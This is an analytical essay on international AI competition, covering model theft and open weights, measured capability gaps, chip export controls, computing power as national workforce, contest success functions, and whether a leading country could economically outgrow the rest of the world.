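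Most customers pay to use the leader's model and don't want to copy it. They get its public capabilities at once, without training anything, but the seller can raise the price or withdraw the service. Segal warns that AI companies could cut off weaker countries in a dispute over taxes or regulation. A country that relies on rented AI may therefore keep up in peacetime but lose access when it is most at odds with the leader.

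### Stolen and freely available models

A model's weights are the parameter values learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary hard drive and take about six hours to send over a fast office connection. A thief would immediately have a model as good as the original without paying to train it.

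The main obstacle to stealing a model is the owner's security, which Aschenbrenner considered very poor in American laboratories. Security includes limits on who can access the model's weights and how much data can leave the building. But a stolen model does not come with the methods for building its successor, so the thief would fall behind again unless it stole the next one too. The thief would also need chips to run the model. Public comparisons of AI models might not reveal a theft, because a government could use a stolen model in secret.

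Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Once released, the weights can't be taken back. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so open-weight models mostly spread the capabilities of slightly weaker competitors. Even so, any country with enough chips can have AI at least as capable as the best open-weight model.

That level is already high. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), security fixes for the Firefox browser that users had not yet received. The model worked backwards from the fixes and built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. It broke six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human input, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. It failed to do the same with Chrome.

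Open weights do not reveal everything about how to make a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. The supply of open models also depends on companies whose release policies change. Meta championed open models in 2024, later moved towards closed ones, and then said it would eventually release open versions. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba, long a major source of open models, withheld the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max when it launched the model in November 2026. Governments could also restrict open releases, but the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

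### How far behind the followers are

The usual measure of a gap is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's newest one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI has its own index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI that covers only hacking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* uses CAISI's own set of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), compares Kimi K3 with American models on two indexes.

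| Comparison | Measure | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 | Raschka |
| Open-weight and closed models, average for early 2026 | ECI | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models on hacking, October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 | Barry |
| Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | ECI | 7 (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
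| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best models, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | About 8 | NIST |
| Kimi K3 and American models, July 2026 | ECI (preliminary) | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 and American models, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |

The last two rows describe the same model in the same week. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as a guide to everyday usefulness more than to general ability, because over half of it consists of short programming problems and agentic tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). That same week, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI.

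Companies can also tune their models to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. The comparison uses only about 110 results, but it suggests that the smaller gaps in the table understate how far behind the followers are.

The measured gap also depends on the date. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it was 64 days behind by Raschka's method. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The gap keeps growing until the next big open release, when it suddenly shrinks. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 94.1 points to 95.5 in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, but OpenAI had already released the newer o1.

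All these figures are backward-looking, and a follower can take longer to reach the leader's present level if the leader has just made a big jump. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and scaling01 calculated that the best Chinese models would match it on the ECI about 11 months later if they kept improving at their usual rate. Moonshot or Z.ai might do it in under nine months if their own faster trends continued. The backward-looking gap at the time was only about half as long.

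Forecasts of whether the gap will close depend heavily on the measure. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete and estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It found that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would catch up in less than a year if both trends continued. Chinese models never catch up on the ECI trends that scaling01 fitted. Mozilla campaigns for open software, and scaling01 relied on an early estimate for Kimi K3, but neither problem explains such a large disagreement. A few months of fast or slow releases can change either forecast.

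Hacking matters a great deal in a conflict. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was four to five months on short tasks that test one skill, and nearly seven on a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks had no defenders. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had matched one that Anthropic released in June. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same while open models had become considerably more dangerous.

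The closest competitors are often in the same country, so an American company that hoped to dominate the world through its AI would first have to get ahead of other American companies. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were level at the top of the ECI, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon a few points behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic took the lead alone in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record.

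### Models that nobody outside can test

Public comparisons can include only models that outsiders can test. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had much stronger models internally, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score privately before the public date.

Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how far public models can lag behind internal ones. Anthropic's employees had a version of it by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and gave it to selected partners. The public did not get a comparable model until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at about 161 on the ECI and Fable 5 at 160. A comparison of public models would therefore have missed Anthropic's real position for about three and a half months, although the version employees used in February may have been weaker than the one announced later.

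Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so not all of the release delay counts towards the American lead. But scaling01 thinks that American companies test their models more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month to the true gap, and that legal uncertainty about dangerous capabilities led them to hold back their best models in the summer of 2026.

Keeping a model internal also prevents rivals from catching up by training on its answers or renting it. But the company gives up sales and what it could learn from customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed companies will pull ahead in one area partly by training directly on feedback from their users. A company that keeps all its models internal can't collect that feedback on the same scale.

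### What chip export controls can and cannot stop

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened and relaxed the rules several times. In December 2025, for example, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. In April 2026, Epoch AI still described Chinese companies as hampered by the controls, and said that future policy was hard to predict.

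Fewer chips mean smaller training runs and, perhaps more importantly, fewer experiments. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as estimated earlier, a company with the same algorithms as its rival but a tenth of the computing power has to wait about 15 months for better algorithms to make up the difference. If distillation cuts the effective shortage to a little over threefold, the wait falls to about eight months, which is close to several of the measured gaps between China and the United States. This calculation ignores growth in the follower's own supply of chips, which would shorten the wait.

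A country's supply of chips also limits what it can do with AI it already has. Export controls can reduce how many copies of a model China can run and how fast those copies run, though they cannot stop it from downloading an open model or using a stolen one. The controls therefore help the leader even when the rival's best model is just as good.

Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Export controls are only one reason for this imbalance, since American companies have also spent enormous sums on data centres. Chinese companies can get around some of the restrictions by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad, and China is trying to make better chips itself. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capabilities is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years but is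 much less sure about what happens after that. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, said that the gap might be widening.

### Will the leaks dry up?

Kokotajlo thinks these routes will matter much less once AI does the research. Leaks, spying and the study of a competitor's products happen at a human pace. If a country's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, its rivals would still need months to buy a new product, take it apart and work out how to make it, by which time it would be obsolete. Eventually almost nobody would know the important secrets, and a foreign government can't place a human spy among AI researchers in a data centre. Kokotajlo expects that the leader could fairly easily stop its AIs from leaking, and that a country with better AI would be harder to hack.

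Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decrease but doubts that they account for much of the current spread of technology. He thinks OpenAI revealed more by selling and publicizing o1 than spies are likely to have stolen. He also sees no reason for AI to speed up copying less than invention. A copier starts with clues, such as a working product, and can use AI to study them. Companies in the leading country would also have a strong reason to sell their technology and build factories abroad, because advanced AI is worth more when it can work with the labour and machines that other countries already have. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort.

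Much of Davidson and Kokotajlo's disagreement came from imagining different rivals. Davidson imagined that other countries would also have powerful AI, while Kokotajlo imagined that one country had superintelligence and the rest had to rely mainly on people for months or years. Kokotajlo accepted that if countries such as Germany and Brazil had their own superintelligent workers, technology might spread almost a hundred times faster too. Therefore, mainly rivals whose AI was already far behind would lose access to leaked technology.

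The harder case is a rival that has superhuman AI but is six months behind. Kokotajlo estimated from *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write in which progress becomes extremely fast, that research six months behind the leader would go about a hundred times more slowly. Davidson conceded that with progress that fast, six months could be a huge advantage, comparable to having a thousand times as many researchers who also think four times faster and are much smarter. A country with the weaker AI might well be too slow to copy the leader's inventions. But he expected progress to slow down eventually, which would let followers get nearly equal AI and perhaps catch up while the leader was still building factories. Kokotajlo thought the leader would build the factories too quickly for that.

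Davidson also pointed out that the answer depends on who sells AI in the leading country. A single company that invented everything itself would have good reason to stop foreign customers from using its AI to copy its products. If it mainly sold AI to other companies, it would earn money from German manufacturers as well as American ones, and the government would have to step in to keep the technology in the country. Two companies with equally good AI would be even more eager to sell.

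Recent measurements offer a weak test of whether copying speeds up as much as research does. If it does, the time gap between leaders and rivals should shrink when progress accelerates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months between open and closed models in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so that gap did not shrink. AISI's figures for the gap in hacking did fall, by roughly a third between 2025 and July 2026, and then stayed about the same. Gaps that stay the same length while AI progress speeds up are closer to what Kokotajlo would expect. But during this period people were still involved in AI research and the leading companies were still selling access to strong models, so his main reasons for expecting fewer leaks did not yet apply.

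## Why equally capable AI does not mean equal power

Even if two rival countries have equally good AI models, one may be able to run many more copies, or have more factories, robots and weapons for its AI to use. How much these differences matter depends on what the countries are competing over, because a modest advantage in resources almost guarantees victory in some contests and only slightly improves the odds in others.

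### Computing power as a workforce

The owner of a trained model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Computing power therefore determines how many AI researchers, analysts or hackers a country has. Suppose two countries have the same model, and each chip can run ten copies at about the speed of a human worker. A country with 5 million chips would have 50 million AI workers, while one with 1 million chips would have 10 million.

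The first country could instead run 10 million copies, the same number as the second, and let each think five times as long. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) point out in *AI and International Security* that AI can do many tasks with a lot of thinking that it cannot do with a little. The two countries could therefore get different results from identical models. The benefit diminishes, though. If each doubling of thinking time adds the same number of points to a test score, as it roughly did for the first reasoning models, thinking five times as long adds only about 2.3 times as many points as thinking twice as long. Making a single copy work five times as fast is harder still, because a model writes its answer piece by piece and each piece depends on the ones before it.

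Having five times as many workers helps most when the work splits easily into separate parts. If the larger country can check a million programs for security flaws in a day, the smaller one needs five days. Research is harder to split because workers have to share laboratories and wait for results. Cotra's formula for AI research, in which labour and experiments matter equally, gives a rough estimate if it also holds for weapons research. With equal laboratories, five times the labour makes research about 2.2 times as fast, so the larger country does 11 years of the smaller one's research in five. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether a country with ten times an adversary's computing power could make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. By the same formula, that country's research would be about 3.2 times as fast.

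### Who has the chips

The real gap between the United States and China is probably at least as large as in this example. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's known computing power in AI clusters as of May 2025 and China had 15 percent, a ratio of about five to one. The newer shares mentioned earlier, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, are 72 percent and about 10 percent, or roughly seven to one. They are based on customs records and production data and include the chips China makes itself.

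The Chinese figures are less certain than the American ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the 2025 data for China as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. Combining these figures gives China 9 to 17 percent of the total, so the American advantage could be between fourfold and eightfold.

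Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally allow. Epoch AI leaves this rented computing power out of its smuggling estimates. Renting gives China more computing power in peacetime, but foreign owners could cut it off in a crisis. Official specifications may also exaggerate what China's own chips can do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, but this comparison uses the chips' rated speed, which may differ from their speed in real use.

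China is unlikely to close the gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if export controls keep Huawei from buying foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

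A country's total computing power also overstates the AI workforce its government could use. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of it serves ordinary customers, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains that even the leading AI developers use only part of the world's supply. For this reason, Pruet and colleagues propose two measures: National Inference Compute, which is how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain, and Compute Mobilization Latency, which is how long a government needs to redirect chips to a national purpose. If the United States had five times as many chips as China but could redirect only 10 percent of them in the first week of a crisis, while China could redirect 60 percent, China would have slightly more AI working on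 the crisis that week.

### What AI needs around it

A workforce of 50 million AIs also needs resources to work with. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated to AI, which could write several times the text of all the books in history in a single day. Yet this capacity has not changed the foundations of national power. The researchers suggest this may be because the AI is not good enough yet or because people have not learned to use it.

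Chips depend on other resources. *AI Sovereignty*, a model of national competition by Clancy and Naugle (2026), measures a country's AI power by its total computing power and the number of advanced models it has. Electricity, water and skilled workers limit both, and a country with plenty of chips but too little electricity must leave some idle. The Hoover Institution's *AI and Global Security* (2026) lists more constraints, including the supply of electricians to build data centres, public opposition, and the capacity of capital markets to finance up to $9 trillion of investment in the next five years.

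Countries also need physical assets and data to turn AI's ideas into weapons or goods. An AI can design a better drone in an afternoon, but making 100,000 of them requires factories, materials and either workers or robots. It may also require data that isn't public, such as how a particular jet engine wears out. China has strengths here that partly offset its shortage of chips. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Existing weapons also matter, because a country that already has hundreds of warships can use AI to improve them, while a country without any has to build them first.

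Organizations can be the hardest part to change. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared a military that can't absorb it to someone sitting down to a feast with their jaw wired shut.

### What happened with electricity

In *Engines of power*, the political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied how armies and navies absorbed electricity, which many people compare to AI. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, which means it keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only when people change other things to suit it. Factories saved little by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and reorganized production around these motors.

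Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies change military power in many small ways, through industry as well as weapons, and only after a long delay. Electricity gave militaries searchlights, telephones, radio and better aiming systems for naval guns, rather than the army-destroying rays that writers in the 1880s and 1890s expected. It also made mass production possible, which helped American industry build more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War. But American factories did not adopt electric power on a large scale until the 1920s, some four decades after the main inventions. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board.

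Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz had predicted that general-purpose technologies would make militaries more equal. Drezner argued that these technologies spread quickly from leaders to laggards. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz expected commercial AI to spread to militaries around the world and narrow the gaps between them, although he also thought that some uses, such as image recognition, would help militaries that were already rich. Ding and Dafoe reply that a military needs civilian engineers, suppliers and infrastructure to use the technology well across hundreds of applications, so a country with a strong civilian industry can pull further ahead even when every country has access to the same invention.

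Ding and Dafoe's main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia around the First World War. Russia's electric mines had damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 it became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat. The Russian military paid for research, trained scientists and subsidized companies. But Russia had few electrical engineers and relied on foreign suppliers for essential parts, which it could not replace when the war cut off imports. At Tannenberg in 1914, where Germany captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers, the Russians had almost no working signal communications and the Germans could read their marching orders. In an earlier draft, *Engines of Power* (2021), Ding and Dafoe calculated that Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

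General poverty or bad leadership might explain this failure just as well, so Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, a new weapon of the same period with few civilian uses. Russia did much better with these. Its Bars-class submarines sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, and British submarines sank 15 there over the whole war. Russia could train a small group of specialists to build and run submarines, but it could not create an entire electrical industry on demand. The comparison makes their explanation more plausible, though they acknowledge that the explanation still rests on two countries and one technology.

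A country today might have access to the same AI models as its rival, just as Russia in 1914 had access to much the same electrical inventions as Britain. But countries with similar access to a technology can differ widely in how much they use it. Between 2000 and 2005, American and Japanese companies could buy much the same computers, yet Americans used computers at nearly twice the rate of the Japanese.

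AI may spread through an economy much faster than electricity did, because it can help with its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to existing machines and explaining to people how to use it. More than a billion people already use AI, four years after ChatGPT appeared. But using a chatbot is more like buying a dynamo than reorganizing a factory around electricity, and AI cannot easily speed up the replacement of old equipment or persuade an admiral to give up authority. Ding and Dafoe thought that even forecasts of a military transformation within 10 to 20 years were too optimistic. Their evidence supports the claim that adoption takes longer than invention, but it is weaker support for any particular number of years for AI.

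A small lead in models matters less if adoption takes a long time. Suppose one army gets a new model six months before its rival but takes eight years to reorganize around it, while the rival takes five. The rival finishes two and a half years earlier. Jeffrey Ding's later book, as described in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), extends the argument to whole economies. Ding argues that countries rose to prominence by spreading general-purpose technologies across many industries, rather than by dominating a few leading ones. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) contrasts China's policy of putting AI into existing industries with American companies' emphasis on breakthroughs. If Ding is right, China's policy could make up for a slightly weaker model.

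In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, think-tank analyst Jacob Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically give a country geopolitical dominance. He examines how AGI might cause the United States or China to gain or lose power and influence, which leaves open the possibility that a country could build AGI and end up weaker. Pruet and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which a government invests too much in the wrong kind of AI and falls behind a rival that spent its money more wisely, perhaps on something other than AI.

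### Why the type of contest matters

Economists have a simple formula for how an advantage in resources affects the chance of winning. If one side has resources *x* and the other has *y*, the first side's chance is

p = x<sup>m</sup> / (x<sup>m</sup> + y<sup>m</sup>)

This is a contest success function. Massoni, Mildenberger and Pietri (2016) trace this version, which depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources, to the economist Gordon Tullock in 1980. The number *m* measures how much having more resources helps a side win. At *m* = 0 resources make no difference, and at a very high *m* the side with more resources nearly always wins.

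| *m* | Chance of winning with 60 against 40 | Chance of winning with five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 69% |
| 1 | 60% | 83% |
| 3 | 77% | 99% |
| 10 | 98% | Almost 100% |

A fivefold advantage in computing power does not by itself put a country in the last column, because computing power is only part of its strength. Suppose computing power counts for a quarter of overall strength and the two countries are equal in everything else. Multiplying computing power by five then multiplies overall strength by the fourth root of five, which is about 1.5, or a ratio of 60 to 40. If the country with fewer chips had twice as much of everything else, it would be stronger, by about 53 to 47. The weights are invented, but they show how a large advantage in chips can lead to a moderate advantage in strength or no advantage.

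Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* applies such functions to military combat, elections, lawsuits and industrial disputes. The *p* in the formula can stand for a share of the prize as well as for the chance of winning all of it. Competition for customers often has a low *m*, since people have different tastes and a smaller company can keep some of the market. The search for a scientific breakthrough often has a low *m* too, because either side might have the lucky idea. Guerrilla wars also tend to have a low *m*, because the weaker side can hide and choose when to fight, and it may care more about the outcome.

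An auction has an extremely high *m*, since the highest bidder gets everything even if the next bid is a dollar lower. Battles in the open can come close to this. In Frederick Lanchester's model of combat, every ship can fire at every enemy ship, so the larger fleet shoots more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 60 ships fight 40 equally good ones to the end, the larger fleet wins with about 45 ships left. Computer trading can also work this way when the fastest system gets the whole profit from a price difference.

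The same conflict can have a low or a high *m* depending on what counts as winning. If the stronger side has a 60 percent chance of winning each of 101 separate battles, and whoever wins most of them wins the war, the stronger side has about a 98 percent chance of winning the war, the same as in a single contest with an *m* of 10. But if the weaker side needs only one success in ten attempts, such as a single break-in to a vital network, and has a 40 percent chance each time, it has a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding.

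Pruet and colleagues describe how more computing power could bring a sudden jump in a country's abilities. Some plans contain traps, in which a move looks good for several steps and turns out badly later. A side that can see ten steps ahead can set traps that a side seeing eight steps ahead will walk into. A fivefold advantage in computing power might not add many steps, though. If a planner has to compare three serious options at each step, looking one step further takes three times as much computing, so five times as much adds between one and two steps. With 30 options at each step, it doesn't add even one. Good planners ignore most bad options, which reduces the computing needed to look ahead, but an opponent with the same model can ignore them too.

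### Why nobody knows m for AI

Economists disagree even about how to calculate each side's chance of winning an ordinary war from its resources. The main alternative formula uses the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio. Suppose 60 against 40 gives the stronger side a 73 percent chance under the difference formula. If both sides double their resources, to 120 against 80, its chance rises to 88 percent, while under the ratio formula it stays the same. Stanford HAI found that the world's AI computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If both countries' supplies keep growing at that rate, the ratio between them will stay at five to one but the difference will grow rapidly, so the leader's chances will improve under the difference formula and stay the same under the ratio formula.

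Military experience gives some support to the difference formula. According to Ewerhart and Sun, each extra soldier should help an army more than the last until it matches a larger enemy, and less than the last after that. The difference formula has this property, but the most popular ratio formula does not. Sung-Ha Hwang proposed a formula that includes both types as special cases and estimated versions of it using data from battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. Because those data cover soldiers and guns, the results may not apply to contests between AI systems.

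Jia and Skaperdas (2011) discuss several obstacles to estimating such functions, and most of them are worse for AI. Data is lacking because no two powers with advanced AI have fought a war, and much of what an analyst would need to know about their resources is secret. Countries also choose their fights. If weak countries usually back down, the wars that do happen are mostly ones in which the weaker side had some hidden reason to expect success, and those wars make strength look less useful than it is. Technology can also change the relationship between strength and victory, so that an estimate from one decade is wrong in the next.

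Researchers could measure *m* in a particular game by letting two copies of the same model compete with unequal computing power. Such an experiment might show, for example, how much extra thinking time helps in a simulated naval battle, but not how much that battle would matter in a real war or what the losing country would do next. Anyone who predicts whether a 60 to 40 advantage would be decisive is therefore assuming a value for *m*, with a higher value making the advantage more decisive.

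### What equal models neutralize

When a rival's model is equally good, the leader's model has no exclusive abilities. If an American model can find a flaw in China's power grid, an equally good Chinese model can find it too, given enough time, and Chinese engineers can repair it. The same applies to designing a drone or predicting an opponent's strategy. This makes the most dramatic scenarios, in which one side's AI does something the other side's cannot understand or imitate, less plausible. But a country is protected only if it uses its AI for defence, and does so quickly enough.

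Clancy and Naugle compare generations of AI to generations of fighter aircraft. A small fleet of fifth-generation fighters can do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones. When both sides fly the same generation, the outcome depends on how many aircraft each has, how well its pilots fly and how fast its factories replace losses. Similarly, if rivals had equally capable AI, computing power, industry and organization would matter more. Between the United States and China, this would set an American advantage in chips against Chinese advantages in electricity and manufacturing.

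Smaller countries would gain less from equally capable models. According to Segal, governments in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Any of them can download a good open model. But a country with 1 percent of the world's AI computing power could run only about one copy for every 72 in the United States, so it would have to choose carefully how to use its copies.

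## Whether the leader could outgrow everyone else economically

A country with more chips, factories and robots than its rivals can use them to build still more. If its advantage kept growing, it might eventually produce almost everything in the world and could outspend all other countries combined on research or weapons. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) because a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

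### Growth that speeds itself up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both kept doubling every 30 years, it would still be eight times as large in a century.

AGI and capable robots could end this pattern. A country cannot quickly turn income into more human workers, but it could turn income into more machines that do the same work. Those machines would produce more income, which would pay for more machines. Davidson represents this loop with a hyperbolic equation, in which an economy grows faster as it gets larger:

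Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t)

Y<sub>0</sub> is the economy's size at the start, t is the number of years since then, and the growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size. Suppose two blocs that neither trade with nor copy each other start at 60 and 40, and k is 0.001. The larger bloc initially grows at 6 percent a year and the smaller one at 4 percent.

| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
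|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Most of the change comes in the last few years, when the larger bloc's output doubles in months. The formula gives that bloc an infinite economy eight months after year 16, so real growth would have to level off before then.

Both blocs follow the same curve, but the smaller one reaches each size 8 years and 4 months later. As with Kokotajlo's accelerating cars, the lead in time stays fixed while the gap widens. Suppose growth eventually levels off at the same top speed for both. The larger economy then ends up 2<sup>L/D</sup> times the size of the smaller one, where L is its lead in years and D is the number of years that output takes to double. The leader's share of the two blocs' combined output would be:

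| Lead | Output doubles every 10 years | Every 2 years | Every year | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years 4 months | 64% | 95% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |
| 2 years | 53% | 67% | 80% | 99.6% |
| 6 months | 51% | 54% | 59% | 80% |

Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce the vast majority of the world's goods. He thinks AI labour and physical infrastructure could both eventually double in weeks, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. With a six-month lead, the leader would produce just 59 percent of output even if economies doubled every year. But a country six months behind in AI may be further behind economically if it also has fewer factories and robots.

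### Trade and self-sufficiency

In the example, each bloc's growth depends only on its own size. Countries that trade can use each other's goods and inventions, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of the world's output. If every country got the same AI at the same time and the United States stopped trading, the others could form a bloc with the remaining 75 percent and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of the world's output to outgrow everyone else.

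Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of world output if it is first to develop AGI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar increase would give the United States about 70 percent, because its output relative to the rest of the world's would go from 25 against 75 to 200 against 75. China might also pass 50 percent if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required an enormous industrial build-out. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

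The comparison with Britain is weak evidence of how fast a leader in AI could pull ahead. *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (Rinehart, 2026) puts British growth at only 2.3 percent a year in its strongest period, about the same as American growth between 2000 and 2025. At that rate, a country would take about 90 years to grow eightfold relative to rivals that didn't grow at all. Britain gained so much because most other countries industrialized decades later or not at all, but rivals with comparable AI would start at about the same time as the leader.

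Even a country that produced more than half of the world's output would depend on others for essential goods. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace them. Davidson replies that a leader could accept losing trade. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, the leader would still produce more than half of the total. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead. An economy that doubled every year or faster would soon recover from the setback.

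His reply works if both sides lose about the same share of their output. If a bloc of 60 lost two-thirds of its output and a bloc of 40 lost only half, each would have 20 left. The side with more complicated industries might well lose a larger share, because it would have more foreign parts to replace.

### Would followers copy the leader?

Davidson thinks the most serious objection is that a follower can grow quickly by copying what the leader has already invented, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He expects American companies to sell AI to foreign manufacturers, so he thinks most manufacturing after AGI will take place outside the United States.

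This could continue even after robots replaced human workers. If American AI helped German engineers build robots that could make more robots, the first generation would be in German factories and would build the next generation there. The United States would then have invented the technology without having most of the machines. American companies might still collect most of the profits, or gradually buy the factories. Davidson leaves that possibility open, but he thinks competition between AI companies would let foreign manufacturers keep much of the gain.

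A government could forbid such sales, which would make its own country poorer in the short run but might increase its share of future world output. Citizens might object that a ban would also make friendly democracies poorer. Davidson sees two ways a ban could still happen. A small group might seize power with the help of obedient AI systems and control the economy tightly enough to stop the sales. Or the United States and its allies might extend their existing controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind, which he thinks is more likely.

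Copying reduces how many years ahead the leader is, so the table above gives a rough idea of its effect. If output doubles every two years, cutting the lead from 8 years and 4 months to 2 years reduces the leader's share from 95 to 67 percent. If followers could copy everything within six months, the share would be 54 percent. Davidson is unsure whether copying would stop the United States, or a bloc that it led, from reaching 90 percent.

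A bloc might also break up because its members distrust each other. In an economy split equally among 100 people, if 51 trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson doubts that such distrust would stop a bloc with a strong common ideology, or a single country, whose government could prevent half of its economy from breaking away.

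### Unclaimed resources in space

A leader could also claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that built solar collectors throughout the solar system would have vastly more energy than everyone else uses today.

The race to claim resources in space might make a country's existing advantage permanent, even if it doesn't increase it. Suppose a country produces 90 percent of the world's output because its technology is far ahead. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, its rivals can catch up and its share will fall. But if it has already claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy, its rivals will still have far fewer resources after their technology catches up.

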